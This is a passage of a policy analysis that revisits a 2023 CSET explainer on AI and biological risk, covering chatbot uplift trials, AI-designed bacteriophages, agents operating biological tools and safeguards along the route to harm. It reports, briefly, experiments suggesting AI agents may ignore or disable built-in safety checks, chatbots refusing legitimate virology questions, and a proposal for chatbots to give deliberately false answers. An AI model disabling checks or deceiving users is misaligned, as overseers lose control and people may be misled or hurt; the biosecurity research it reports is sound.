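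In another trial, ten biologists used Claude Mythos Preview to plan a catastrophic attack of their own design. Graders judged that no plan both benefited a lot from the model and was likely to succeed. Anthropic also asked more than a dozen specialists to rate the model's help from 0 to 4. The median rating was 2, meaning the model saves an expert meaningful time and fills gaps in their knowledge of neighbouring fields. Nobody gave it a 4, the score for advice comparable to a world-leading expert's.

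The explainer's division of users into two kinds stops working well when a trained biologist uses a model to fill gaps in neighbouring fields. Several specialists told Anthropic that the model was most useful where they knew least, although one warned that people are also worst at noticing errors there. Batalis's description of faster literature searches and routine help is still fairly accurate for someone working within their own specialty, but it is out of date for a trained biologist who needs to do something outside it.

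An exercise that Anthropic reported in September 2026 suggests the same. Five biologists with doctorates, each paired with an expert in using language models, had 16 hours to plan how to protect a crop from an engineered disease. Two of the biologists specialized in plant disease. Their teams scored slightly higher on average, but graders could not reliably tell which plans were theirs, and the best team without a specialist beat one of the specialists' teams on every measure. Seven of the nine participants who gave a rating thought the task would have been impossible without the model. No team worked without it, so the exercise didn't test whether they were right.

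Batalis's view that chatbots are better with known threats than with new ones has held up well. Specialists and generalists told Anthropic in September 2026 that its latest model, Claude Mythos 5.1, rarely supplied ideas they lacked. It tended to return to the same design however they worded the request. But this limit is less reassuring than it was in 2023. In June 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5 fell short of its threshold for help with new kinds of weapon, but said this was much less clear than for earlier models. It also thought that the model, without safeguards, could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

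Written plans are limited evidence because a grader can find the errors in a protocol but can't tell whether its author could carry it out, or would notice and correct the errors while working.

### The laboratory trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of whether chatbots help beginners with physical laboratory work. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with minimal laboratory experience spent eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory working on five tasks, three of which made up the core sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to have access to the internet and chatbots from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and the other 76 to have access to only the internet.

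The participants received safety training and a short course on using chatbots, but nobody taught them the laboratory techniques, and they had to work out which materials they needed. The chatbots ran without the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions. The staff who assessed the results did not know which group each sample came from.

Four people with chatbots (5.2%) and five without (6.6%) completed the core sequence. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 people with a strong record of accurate predictions, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virology experts, most of whom had expected a very different result. According to Hong and colleagues, the forecasts were that 27% would complete the sequence with chatbots and 12% without. METR, one of whose staff helped run the trial, writes that the result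 led several people to lower their estimates of the current risk somewhat.

But so few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. If chatbots had doubled the odds of completing the core sequence, the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting the effect.

Other measures favoured the chatbots. People who had them were ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the team tracked. On one basic task, 69% of the chatbot group succeeded, compared with 55% of the internet-only group, and they finished about six days sooner. The difference in success narrowly missed statistical significance, though it was significant among people who attended nearly every session.

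Hong and colleagues then combined all the tasks in an analysis they had not planned in advance. They estimated that chatbots made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The best guess is therefore a modest benefit, though there may be none. A very large benefit is unlikely, at least for those models and users.

This is close to what Batalis expected. Chatbots helped people get started and work faster, but most still failed. Participants in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single chatbot, perhaps because manual skills are easier to learn by watching someone do them.

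There are several reasons to be careful about applying the result to real attackers. Most participants were undergraduates and half came from biological fields, so many knew more science than the naive user in the explainer. They had a laboratory and materials that an attacker would have to obtain. On the other hand, they could work only four hours a day and could not study at home, and 40% of the chatbot group never uploaded a picture for advice. A determined person might use the same tools better. (People who used the chatbots more were no more likely to succeed at the one task for which the team checked this.)

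The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that AI developers set up, helped fund the trial. Hong and colleagues state that funders advised on the design but had no authority over it.

### Why the people with chatbots failed

If lack of manual skill was the main obstacle, better chatbots might not help much. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, went back to the trial's records to check whether it was. They worked with colleagues at RAND and at SecureBio, the non-profit that helped to create the virology test.

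Rodriguez and colleagues looked at one of the core tasks, which began with planning that people could do entirely on a computer. In the original analysis, 56 of the 60 people with chatbots who got as far as requesting materials had requested the right ones. But many had requested several options, including the right ones, and then used the wrong ones. From the laboratory notebooks, Rodriguez and colleagues found that only 33 had chosen correctly, and 29 of those had also used the right method. Twelve people completed the task.

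So about half of the 60 had gone wrong before manual skill could matter. Among the 29 with a workable plan, 41% succeeded, about twice the rate from the original figures. That rate probably overstates how well the others would have done with better advice, since people who plan well may also be more careful in the laboratory. And 17 of the 29 still failed, so physical skill remained a serious obstacle.

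Batalis expected chatbots to be useful for information and hands-on work to be harder, but in this task the chatbots often got the information wrong. This matters for the future because wrong advice is easier to fix than poor manual skills. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly worded questions better. They expect a new trial could find more uplift, but they assessed only the quality of the advice and did not have new participants do the work.

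Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) go further in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, arguing that the simplest route to misuse requires only basic laboratory skills, so governments should not count on attackers' inexperience for protection. They rely mainly on their team's laboratory experience, which is weaker evidence than a trial. But the trial offers some support, because more than half of the people with only the internet succeeded at a basic task that the designers had expected to be hard to learn without a teacher.

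The explainer's claim about hands-on skill is therefore weaker, but not wrong. Lack of skill still stops many beginners, but some failures that seemed to come from lack of skill were caused by bad advice from 2025 chatbots. It is unclear how much of the barrier remains with 2026 models.

The question is also slow to answer. The trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year, and AI companies launched four leading models during it. METR's post proposes a new trial about every six months. It adds that studies of experts will be harder to run, because experts are difficult to recruit and success at original research is hard to define. That leaves a gap in the evidence on experts, since the trials with trained biologists tested only their written work and not their practical ability.

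Anthropic has not waited for more trials before treating its strongest models as able to give significant help with known weapons to people with, for example, an undergraduate science degree. It acknowledges that this is hard to be sure of, and the decision is a precaution, not a measurement. Even so, the concern has moved well beyond the earlier main question of whether a chatbot could help more than a search engine.

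### Accidents and new attackers

Batalis warned that wrong advice from a chatbot could cause an accident, and there is now plenty of evidence that chatbots give such advice. Reviewers of Claude Mythos 5.1 found that some of its figures were wrong by a factor of ten and others were guesses. Anthropic observed that people who knew how to challenge the model caught its errors more often, while others carried them forward. Novices are also overconfident. In Zhang and colleagues' study, novices with chatbots scored only about 45% when they said they were completely certain.

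The claim is plausible but untested, and none of this is evidence of actual accidents. The laboratory trial used harmless materials chosen in advance, and its participants were supervised and had safety training, so it didn't test what happens when someone relies on a chatbot for safety advice at home.

Wrong advice can also make an attack fail, and Zhang and colleagues suggest using this deliberately. They think plausible but false answers could deter attackers better than refusals, because someone who is refused knows to look elsewhere. Batalis's warning is a good reason to be wary of this idea, because a chatbot can't always tell an attacker from a student, and a student who trusts a false answer about laboratory work could get hurt.

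The claim that belief in chatbots could attract new attackers is harder to test. Researchers recruit and pay the people in their trials, so the trials can't show who would try this unprompted. But in the laboratory trial, people without chatbots became more convinced over the eight weeks that one would have helped them, while people who had one became less convinced that it was helping. If outsiders generally overrate chatbots in this way, some may attempt things they would otherwise have thought impossible, regardless of how good the chatbots really are.

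Reports of real misuse have so far involved people with scientific training. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, describes five cases that Anthropic disclosed in September 2026, in which scientists used Claude for research that could have supported the development of biological weapons. These cases are therefore more relevant to what chatbots add for knowledgeable users than to whether they attract beginners. A company can report only the cases it notices, and five cases from one developer don't show how common such use is.

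## What biological design tools add to biological risk

Batalis's 2023 explainer also covers biological design tools, and its claims about them depend on how scientists actually use one.

### How a design tool works

Suppose a company wants a protein drug that blocks a molecule involved in inflammation. Proteins are chains of units called amino acids, and even a short chain has more possible sequences than anyone could make and test. So the company's scientists use a design tool trained on known protein sequences and structures, which contain patterns such as which sequences tend to fold into stable shapes. The most common source of training data is a public archive of protein structures. Epoch AI could identify the training data for 1,009 recent models, and 159 of them used this archive.

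The scientists then specify which molecule to block, where the drug should attach to it, and perhaps a size limit. The tool generates many candidate sequences, and it or another tool scores them on how likely they are to fold properly and attach to the target. The scientists keep the best few dozen.

After the computer work, scientists make the proteins in a laboratory and measure what they do, and many fail. The scientists use the results to adjust their criteria or retrain the model, then repeat the process. Biologists call this the design-build-test-learn cycle. EBRC's *Risk Mitigation for Biological Design Tools* (2025), for which Batalis and Venkatram gave interviews, describes how design tools speed it up.

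Biological design tools save time by reducing the number of bad ideas that reach the laboratory, and they can detect patterns that no researcher would find by hand. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, stress in *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025) that these tools don't replace testing.

### What CSET claimed in 2023

Batalis argued that these tools help trained scientists most. A user has to choose a biological system to work on, a suitable tool and its settings, which requires some understanding of how changing a molecule affects the system around it. In 2023, these steps also required programming. The user then has to compare the predictions and make and test the most promising designs.

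Batalis also expected the largest effect on risk to come from new or modified agents. Scientists can already produce known pathogens and toxins with conventional methods, so a design tool would mainly make that work more efficient or help a product get past the checks on DNA orders. For a new agent, the tool could help with the design itself.

The explainer was cautious about how well these tools work. The same biological change can have different effects in a test tube, in cells and in an animal, so a model trained on one kind of experiment may poorly predict the results of another. Training data often come from a few cell lines or populations, and results differ between laboratories because of small differences in method. Once thousands of such results are in one dataset, people can easily forget these problems and trust the model too much.

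Batalis raised this mainly as a safety problem, because a researcher trying to weaken a pathogen might follow a bad prediction and make it more dangerous.

A design tool that is wrong 95% of the time can still be useful to a laboratory that can test 300 designs, but not to someone who can barely make one. The tools' unreliability is therefore a good reason to think that experts benefit more than novices, but a much weaker reason to think that skilled, well-equipped attackers would gain nothing from them.

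CSET's view was common. MITRE (2024), a non-profit that does research for the US government, also described these tools as harder to use than chatbots but capable of more significant results. It expected a lack of hands-on knowledge, materials and equipment to hold most users back.

### From "design tools" to "AI-enabled biological tools"

CSET switched to its wider term in December 2024 because "design" suggests that a model generates something new, according to a footnote in *Anticipating Biological Risk* (Batalis 2024). But scientists can also use models that only predict or interpret in a design project. For example, they can devise a change by traditional methods and use a model to predict its effect. A rule that covered only generative models would exclude these models.

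The National Academies report adopted the same term a few months later. But the wider term covers a huge number of models that nobody has any reason to restrict, so someone has to decide which ones matter, which Batalis calls an open question. A model that predicts how easily a pathogen spreads is an obvious candidate for access controls, while a general model of protein structure is a less obvious one, even though someone could misuse it too.

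### Why safeguards are difficult

Biological tools are harder to restrict than chatbots because their useful and harmful abilities are often the same. A chatbot can refuse to discuss past biological attacks and still work well. *RFI Response* (Batalis and Venkatram, 2024), CSET's comment to NIST, gives the example of a model that makes proteins more stable. The physics is the same for a common research protein, a medicine and a toxin, so a model that works on the first two will also work on the third.

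This makes the models hard to evaluate. Asking whether a biological model could produce something harmful is pointless if the answer is always yes. If a model does badly on a harmful task, it may just be a bad model, and Batalis and Venkatram point out that an evaluator who tests only for harmful outputs can't tell whether that is the reason. They also say the standard methods, such as question sets and attempts to break safeguards, are most developed for chatbots and need a lot of adapting for biological models.

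The stability example is convincing, but it doesn't apply equally to every tool. Stability is a property of all proteins, whereas how a virus infects human cells is a much narrower subject that a developer can leave out. According to Epoch AI, the developers of Evo 2, a large model trained on DNA, excluded certain viral sequences from its training data. So developers can separate some dangerous knowledge from the rest by topic, even if the same physics applies to harmful and harmless proteins.

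CSET objects that leaving data out may make the model worse at the research it was built for. It may also create what Batalis and Venkatram call a "blind spot", because a model that has never seen a class of dangerous molecules hasn't learned to avoid them. A blind spot is plausible, but they give no example of one, and a small exclusion limited to regulated pathogens would presumably hinder most researchers very little. They accept that it might be possible to define such a subset.

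The other difficulty is that university groups develop many of these tools and publish them openly so that other scientists can check and reuse the work. Developers can monitor users or verify who they are only if they keep control of the model. Batalis notes that many academic groups don't have the money or staff to run a controlled service. If governments required one, they would probably have to help pay for it. Controlled access could also hurt researchers with small budgets, some of whom use these tools to avoid expensive experiments.

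Keeping one tool closed may not achieve much for long, either. An open competitor to AlphaFold 3, Google DeepMind's model of how proteins and other molecules fit together, appeared six months after the original. It had comparable abilities and took a quarter of the computing power to train, according to Teran's *AIxBio Horizon Scan Winter 2025-2026* (2026), which NTI published after interviews with 21 experts.

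### How many models there are, and how many have safeguards

Epoch AI later searched for biology-related AI models released since September 2024, in a project commissioned by Sentinel Bio, which funds biosecurity work. Software screened about 34,000 papers and extracted details from the relevant ones, yielding 1,196 models. Researchers reviewed 72 of the most notable models by hand.

The results support CSET's description of the field. Universities produced most of the models, although companies are much more prominent among the notable ones. Only 3.8% of the models are available solely through a controlled programming interface, and about 58% come with public code for running them. But only 23% have public weights, the numbers a model learns in training. A user who has the code without the weights usually has to train the model again, which takes data and some skill.

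Only 3.2% of the 1,196 models have any safeguards on record, and over half of those are large general-purpose language models such as GPT-5.2, which Epoch AI included in the count. Among the biology-specific models, about 17 (1.4%) have safeguards on record. Of all the models, 2.5% have a documented pre-release risk assessment.

These percentages could be somewhat too low. Researchers checked every model the software listed as having safeguards, but not all the models it listed as having none. Developers may also have taken precautions without writing about them. Epoch AI didn't assess whether the safeguards work.

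It is harder to say how worrying this is. Tools for engineering proteins and designing small molecules, mostly drugs, make up about half of the database, and most of them have little need for biosecurity safeguards. It would be much more informative to know how many of the models that predict the properties of pathogens have safeguards, as a share of the total. Epoch AI tracks those models as a separate, smaller category, but it has removed the safeguard details from the public database and gives them only to people with a legitimate interest. That seems sensible, though it means most readers can't check the most important figure.

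Other counts are quite different. *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*, a RAND report by Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026), cites an index of more than 1,100 AI-enabled tools released since 2019. *Biological AI models* (2026), from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, uses a dataset of 480. Each project defined its scope differently, so comparing the totals doesn't show how fast the field is growing.

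### Viruses designed with AI

The National Academies report *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* was the most thorough check on CSET's scientific claims when it came out in 2025. Its committee looked at three tasks: designing single molecules such as proteins and toxins, modifying an existing pathogen to make it more harmful, and designing a new virus from scratch. The committee found that AI tools could already help with the first but were limited in the other two, because they could not accurately predict how an agent causes disease or spreads. It blamed gaps in biological understanding and a lack of good data, much as Batalis had.

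The report is a narrow account of what was scientifically possible at the time. The committee excluded general-purpose chatbots, saw no classified information and did not intend the report as a threat assessment.

Part of that account soon went out of date. Researchers used versions of Evo, the DNA model, to design complete genomes for bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria, starting from a well-known one. Schneier (2026), in *AI Is Learning to Write Genetic Code*, reports that the models produced about 700,000 potential designs. The researchers made 285 of them, and 16 were working viruses. Teran gives 302 designs instead of 285, but on either count about one in twenty worked.

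Some of the 16 viruses attacked the bacteria better than the natural virus did. They also overcame bacteria that had become resistant, according to CIDRAP's *AI-created bacteriophage overcame resistant bacterial strains, but experts emphasize need for safeguards* (2026). The laboratory results exceeded expectations, according to Kovac's *AI just created a virus not found in nature*. Viruses that overcome resistance could be valuable in medicine, since doctors are running out of antibiotics that work against some infections.

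The result supports two of CSET's claims from 2023, since the tools helped create something new and the people who used them were experts with a laboratory. About 95% of the chosen designs failed, which fits the explainer's warning that predictions often fail in living systems. But the result also shows that this failure rate matters little to a team that can test a few hundred candidates.

This is still far from designing a human pathogen. Teran explains that the researchers started with a template, gave the model extra training and used filters specific to this type of virus. Killing bacteria in a dish is also much simpler than infecting a person, surviving the immune system and spreading to somebody else. The experiment overturns the Academies' general doubts about designing a virus at all, but not their doubts about designing a pandemic agent.

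Later work also suggests that the data problem is real. According to evaluations in Teran's spring 2026 scan, large biological models still do poorly on cases unlike their training data and are particularly weak at predicting the effects of mutations in viruses. Tools built for one purpose generally beat the large general models, although extra training might close the gap. Experts in the earlier scan disagreed about whether DNA models such as Evo were revolutionary or underwhelming, and about what holds progress back. Some blamed the data, while others thought the existing data were already sufficient for a smarter model.

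Data are scarcest for unusual biological phenomena, which are often the ones that matter for misuse. This shortage limits what the models can do today, but it is not permanent protection, because laboratories can collect more data and companies are already building private datasets to get ahead of their competitors.

Batalis commented on the AI-designed viruses in The Washington Post in August 2026. CSET's short notice of the article, *AI & Tech Brief* (2026), doesn't quote her. According to the notice, the article discusses possible new vaccines and treatments for resistant bacteria, as well as the concern that someone could use AI to design a dangerous human pathogen.

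Other experts have drawn firmer conclusions. Some experts in CIDRAP's report think nobody should use this method to generate viruses that infect humans, animals or plants, and want developers to keep sensitive viral sequences out of training data. That goes further than CSET's 2024 comment, which emphasized the drawbacks of restricting data. In *Newly created viruses are a warning*, Guerra (2026) argues for building several layers of defence before anyone demonstrates a weapon made with AI, which is close to CSET's position. Jason Kaelber, a Rutgers University virologist, considers the danger real but not a threat to civilization, and thinks much of the safety debate focuses on the wrong targets (Kaelber and Wiley, 2026, in *The Real Risk of AI-Designed Viruses*).

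### Can a chatbot run the tools for a novice?

According to the 2023 explainer, beginners could use design tools only with a chatbot that could interpret a request in plain language, choose and program the right tool, and explain the results. The chatbot would then need to write laboratory instructions or control the equipment itself. Batalis called such systems "interpreters" and judged them not mature enough to fully enable a beginner.

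A footnote explained that chatbots in the published studies gave instructions, completed single steps of a task that a biologist had to finish, or required a user who was a good programmer. Some of the more impressive results came from chemistry, where the tasks were relatively simple.

Language models that can plan a task, use other software and correct their own mistakes, usually called agents, can now do much of this. The most direct evidence on agents' use of biological tools comes from Lee and colleagues at RAND, who tested agents built on seven leading models.

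One part of the test covered choosing a tool. The agents could search the web, and in one version they picked from a list of 53 tools, so guessing would rarely have worked. Many scored around 80% when the question simply described a function, such as designing a protein. All seven did worse on questions that described a realistic project. (These were different questions, so the drop doesn't measure the effect of context alone.)

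The other part tested whether each agent could navigate the software for two tools, one for prediction and one for protein design, and complete a basic task with each. The agents often succeeded, but most did not succeed every time. They frequently failed because they mishandled data or made mistakes while working alone. Giving them more biological detail didn't reliably help.

Many of the agents' failures were ordinary software problems rather than failures to understand biology, so better programming skills could prevent them. Because AI agents have been improving fastest at software, it would be unwise to rely on such failures as a barrier.

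Models have gone from rarely or never succeeding to succeeding often. In earlier OpenAI tests, which Lee and colleagues cite, a specially trained version of GPT-4o succeeded in 10% of attempts at a task with a protein structure tool, and the other models, including o1, never succeeded. The tasks were different, so the scores aren't directly comparable, but the change is large.

The study has important limits. The tasks were simple, and nobody checked whether the proteins the agents produced would work. A real project would also involve filtering and testing many candidates. RAND had in mind a user with a background in the life sciences but no experience with these tools, who already knows more than CSET's scientifically naive user.

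The models with private weights often refused questions or tasks that carried some risk. For those models, part of the remaining barrier is company policy, which can change, rather than a lack of ability.

SecureBio's *How frontier AI models perform on viral DNA assembly tasks* compared how AI agents and biologists with doctorates and some coding experience performed on computer-based tasks. The agents consistently matched or beat the biologists where the procedure was well documented, but their results were mixed on tasks that needed biological creativity. SecureBio concluded that AI was making some technical steps accessible to more people, but could not yet automate the whole process.

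The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (31 July 2026) gives a similar assessment of current capabilities but a more worried forecast. It cites the RAND study as evidence that agents can already do the initial work of selecting and operating tools. The Forum expects that agents may be able to coordinate several advanced tools through a whole project "in the near future". Its members are AI developers, who have little reason to exaggerate the dangers of their own products but may want to shape how others regulate them. The prediction is a judgement based on expert discussions, and no experiment supports its timing.

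Teran reports that general coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex have made the code of biological tools easier to use than the dedicated scientific agents of mid-2025 did, though safeguards hinder legitimate work. In April 2026 OpenAI released GPT-Rosalind, a biology model that can connect to more than 50 scientific tools and data sources. It closely resembles the interpreter that Batalis described, except that only approved organisations can use it.

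#### Laboratory equipment

The last item on Batalis's list, control of the equipment, is the least advanced. CSET's comment to NIST treats automated laboratory systems as a separate kind of AI risk because they carry out designs in the physical world. An automated laboratory may be able to follow harmful instructions without the person who would have to carry them out if they came from a chatbot.

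In a project by OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks, GPT-5 designed and ran 36,000 experiments, using the results of each round to plan the next. But Teran's experts say today's remote-controlled laboratories can automate only particular workflows and can't switch between tasks as a human researcher would. Language models can write code for robots that handle liquids, yet even advanced laboratories usually need a person to do some of the physical work. Because the 36,000 experiments were of a similar kind, they show that AI can run a suitable process at scale, but not that it can make any design it is given.

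The table compares the explainer's requirements with the evidence from 2026.

| What a chatbot would need to do | How far it had got by mid-2026 |
|---|---|
| Understand a request in plain language | Agents do this routinely |
| Choose a suitable tool | Around 80% for many models on simple questions, and lower on realistic projects |
| Program and run the tool | Often possible for basic tasks, but unreliable |
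| Explain the results | The Frontier Model Forum expects agents to help, but the RAND tests concentrated on choosing and running tools |
| Write laboratory instructions or control equipment | Written protocols still contain serious errors, and automated laboratories handle only certain workflows |

For a biologist who can't program, most of the barrier that Batalis described in 2023 is gone. An AI agent can find the tool, install it and get it running, and the biologist can judge whether the output makes sense. More people can therefore use design tools.

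The change is smaller for someone with no scientific training. They can now get a design out of a tool, which was unlikely in 2023, but they can't reliably tell a promising design from a useless one. If only one in twenty of the experts' designs worked after careful selection, a novice with a single unfiltered design would probably fail. They would also face the laboratory problems that stopped most beginners in the chatbot trial. Batalis's conclusion that interpreters can't fully enable a beginner therefore still holds, though it now depends much more on the difficulty of the laboratory work than on that of the computer work.

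More accurate tools would weaken this protection, because a novice would need fewer attempts. Teran's experts expect newer models to reduce laboratory testing, and they think language models could run biological projects as well as human experts within two to five years. In her spring scan, Teran adds that laboratories in which AI designs, tests and retrains in a continuous loop may remove the need for hands-on expertise.

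Fully automated laboratories would also remove the trained technicians who can now stop or report a suspicious experiment, so the system itself would need built-in checks. Checks inside each biological tool probably won't be enough. The Frontier Model Forum cites experiments suggesting that AI agents may ignore or disable such checks, and it recommends combining them with controls on the agents, the services that host the agents and the purchase of DNA.

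## The steps that lead to biological harm and the policies for each

In December 2024, Batalis argued for spreading controls over many steps, most of which have little to do with AI. Batalis's later paper, *Anticipating Biological Risk*, divides the route to biological harm into steps and matches experts' existing safety proposals to the steps they would affect. Few of the proposals are CSET's own. CSET's contribution is to show where each one applies, which helps policymakers work out where a new rule would take effect and whom it would reach.

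### Two pathways and two phases

The two pathways to biological harm are deliberate misuse and a laboratory accident during legitimate research. Both start with a planning phase, when people gather information and write a protocol, and continue with a physical phase, when they obtain and work with materials.

| Step | Deliberate misuse | Laboratory accident | Policies Batalis places there |
|---|---|---|---|
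| Idea (planning) | Someone decides to pursue a weapon | A scientist forms a hypothesis | Disease surveillance and tracing an agent's source, to deter attackers |
| Research (planning) | The attacker gathers information and may design an agent | The scientist does the same | Safeguards on AI models, safety training for researchers |
| Funding (planning) | Not described | The scientist applies for a grant | Safety and reporting conditions on grants |
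| Materials (physical) | The attacker obtains equipment, supplies and samples | The scientist does the same | Monitoring or restricting risky materials |
| Handling (physical) | The attacker produces the agent and prepares it for use | The scientist runs experiments | Customer checks and security standards at laboratories for hire |
| Release (physical) | The attacker deploys the agent | Containment fails | Intelligence and police work, laboratory biosafety |
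| Spread (outcome) | Infections may pass to other people | Infections may pass to other people | Public health preparedness |
| Publication (outcome) | Not described | The scientist publishes results that others could misuse | Weighing risks and benefits before publication |

Real projects don't always follow these steps in order. A scientist whose experiment fails may return to planning, for example, or try a different supplier. Batalis thinks the safeguards work in whatever order the steps occur. That is true of a check on every purchase, but a review done once, before a grant is awarded, can miss a later change of plan.

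### Safeguards on AI models

Batalis places the safeguards on AI models at the research step and lists them in order from a model's development to its use. Nearly all have drawbacks.

Training developers in biosafety and biosecurity is probably the cheapest policy. A developer who has never thought about misuse won't test for it. The government could pay for a voluntary course, or require developers to take one before they can get grants or use certain databases or computing power. Batalis mentions no drawback, and it is hard to think of a serious one. But a course can't stop a developer who understands the risk and releases the model anyway.

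Developers can also limit what a chatbot will discuss by penalising certain answers during training or by adding filters that block questions and replies. Companies with different attitudes to risk will set different limits, and determined users may get past them. Batalis expected limits to discourage less motivated people and cited early evidence that getting past them takes extra time and effort. Most novices in the 2026 study reported no trouble with safeguards, which suggests that this expectation was optimistic for the chatbots of 2025.

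Topic limits hinder legitimate scientists. *'Too Dangerous to Release' Is Becoming AI's New Normal*, an April 2026 TIME article republished by Jaano Junction, reports that many chatbots refuse to discuss which mutations made COVID-19 spread more easily. James Diggans, who runs biosecurity policy at the DNA company Twist Bioscience and reviewed Batalis's report before publication, told TIME that the refusals are frustrating but right. Batalis also thinks losing some information from chatbots is acceptable, such as the details of past biological attacks.

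Removing risky data from training can weaken a biological tool, which gives developers a reason not to do it. Users can also retrain an open model on the data its developers left out. Another option is to check who gets sensitive datasets and large amounts of computing power, so that only approved developers can build certain models. Batalis expected limits on computing power to become less effective as small specialised models improved. One example is the open competitor to AlphaFold 3, which needs less computing power.

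#### Who may use a model

Access controls let a developer limit who can use a powerful model. The developer has to screen customers much as a DNA company does, which takes time and money. The world has a huge number of research institutions, staff move between them often, and a reviewer may not recognise a new company or a small foreign university.

This became a practical problem in April 2026, when OpenAI limited GPT-Rosalind to approved organisations and Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos, mainly because of its ability to find weaknesses in software. Batalis told TIME that it is harder to define a "legitimate" researcher outside American institutions, which could be unfair to scientists abroad. She also pointed out that there are far fewer biological attacks than cyberattacks to learn from. This makes it much harder to know how much harm a restriction on a biology model prevents.

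Access controls also have political opponents. David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, warned that restricting the most advanced American models could undercut the administration's AI strategy, according to Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026).

The protection may not last long, either. The TIME article cites an Epoch AI estimate that open models have trailed the best closed ones by three to seven months. For specialised tools, it is often already too late. Transformer's *AI and synthetic DNA could be a lethal combination* reports that RAND and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, classed 13 biological tools as high-risk, and that eight of them are open source.

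#### Monitoring and reporting

A company that hosts its own model can log what people ask and look for worrying patterns. The logs can also help investigators trace an attack afterwards. Kaelber (2026) reports in *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses* that the users in the five cases of possible weapons research that Anthropic disclosed in September 2026 had hidden their country. Monitoring can therefore find people whom location checks miss, though it depends on the company keeping control of the model.

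Batalis would add a system for reporting harms that nobody predicted. Reporting could be compulsory for developers, voluntary, or open to the public. Batalis doesn't estimate the system's cost or say who should run it. Someone would have to sort real warnings from false alarms, which is a lot of work without a definition of a reportable harm.

Most of these measures are still optional. The Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard, says safeguards on the most advanced models are mostly voluntary and that American governance of AI and biology is fragmented and slow.

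### How to test a model

Batalis also wanted developers to assess models before release, but found no standard guidelines defining a biological risk or the results developers should report. She suggested starting from existing rules on risky research and exports.

In October 2024, the US AI Safety Institute, then a unit of NIST, asked for comments on this in NIST's *Safety Considerations for Chemical and/or Biological AI Models* (2024). CSET's response is dated 3 December, the same day as Batalis's report.

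Batalis and Venkatram advised the institute to separate two questions that people often confuse: whether a model can do something, such as answer a difficult question about viruses, and whether that ability is useful to a person who wants to cause harm. Written tests measure only the model's ability, and they have familiar problems. Scores rise until every good model gets nearly full marks, developers start to train for the test, and the questions may leak into the training data.

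Studies with human users can test how useful AI is, but people vary a great deal. In RAND's early study of attack planning, differences in expertise probably affected the results more than access to a chatbot did. Batalis and Venkatram distinguish help that makes a harmful task quicker or easier from help that makes the result more dangerous.

Later evidence supports the advice to separate ability from usefulness. By 2025 a chatbot could outscore most expert virologists on written questions, yet beginners with chatbots were no more likely than those without them to complete the core tasks of the laboratory trial. A regulator who looked only at the test scores would have expected a much larger effect.

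The tests also need to fit the type of AI. Evaluators might measure how accurate a design tool's predictions are, or how many steps of an experiment an automated laboratory completes successfully. Batalis and Venkatram also suggest watching ordinary scientists use the tools, since a developer who knows what normal use looks like can spot unusual use more easily.

Toner has since questioned whether release is the right time to test a model. Companies want to launch quickly, so there will be pressure to rush any test required before release, she told Axios in *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* (2026). A model can also leak, or staff can misuse it, before it is released. Toner would instead assess each company's most capable models regularly, perhaps every quarter. For large companies, this improves on the option in Batalis's report, but it would do little about a university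 group that builds one specialised tool and puts it online.

#### Better biological data

Batalis and Venkatram also asked the government to improve the data that biological models learn from. Protein structures are in one well-organised archive, but data on which genes are active in a cell are scattered across many databases that record them differently. They proposed that NIST set common standards, partly so that the United States can compete with China.

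This may be right for medicine and the economy, but it could also make biological models more dangerous. These models are still poor at predicting how viruses behave, partly because good data are scarce. CSET wants data that support innovation "without unduly increasing risk", but the comment doesn't explain how to improve the data without also improving models that someone could misuse.

### Following one rule through both pathways

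The government could combine several measures that Batalis describes by requiring every laboratory with a federal grant to have its projects reviewed for risk, follow the national biosafety manual, and buy DNA only from companies that screen their orders.

A university team that wants to study how a virus causes disease must describe the work when it applies for funding, so a reviewer can question the plan before anyone touches the virus. A university committee decides what containment the work needs. The team then buys materials from a company that checks its orders, and works in a laboratory with trained staff and suitable equipment. The university also has a plan in case someone is exposed. These safeguards cover almost every step that could lead to harm, and make an accident less likely or less serious.

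A company that funds the same research itself doesn't have to do any of this. Its scientists may be just as careful, and many companies follow the manual anyway, but the government may not know about the project. Of the federal oversight mechanisms that Batalis lists, only the Federal Select Agent Program, which registers holders of certain dangerous pathogens and toxins, applies regardless of who funds the research.

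An attacker working alone never applies for a grant, so the rule doesn't cover any of their steps. It might still help indirectly, because some DNA companies may screen all their orders to keep their university customers, and a well-run laboratory is harder to steal from. The rule would cover an attacker who already works in a funded laboratory, but the review relies on scientists describing their plans honestly.

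Batalis suggests that private funders add their own safety reviews, and mentions a voluntary agreement among funders, the International Bio Funders Compact. These measures could cover foundations and the scientists they support, but not a company that spends its own money, and they would be no use against an attacker.

Some of the rules described in Batalis's report have changed. In January 2025, President Trump revoked the 2023 executive order on AI, and the July 2026 ban on funding dangerous gain-of-function research replaced the 2024 policy. The gap remains because the new policy also works mainly through federal funding.

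### Laboratories and materials

Some of the most practical proposals concern ordinary laboratory safety. University biosafety officers often have too many duties and too few resources. Batalis relays proposals to hire and train more of them, and to let laboratories report accidents and near misses without blame. She also wants research on basic questions, such as how well containment materials work as they age. These measures would reduce accidents whether or not AI is involved, and would restrict little research.

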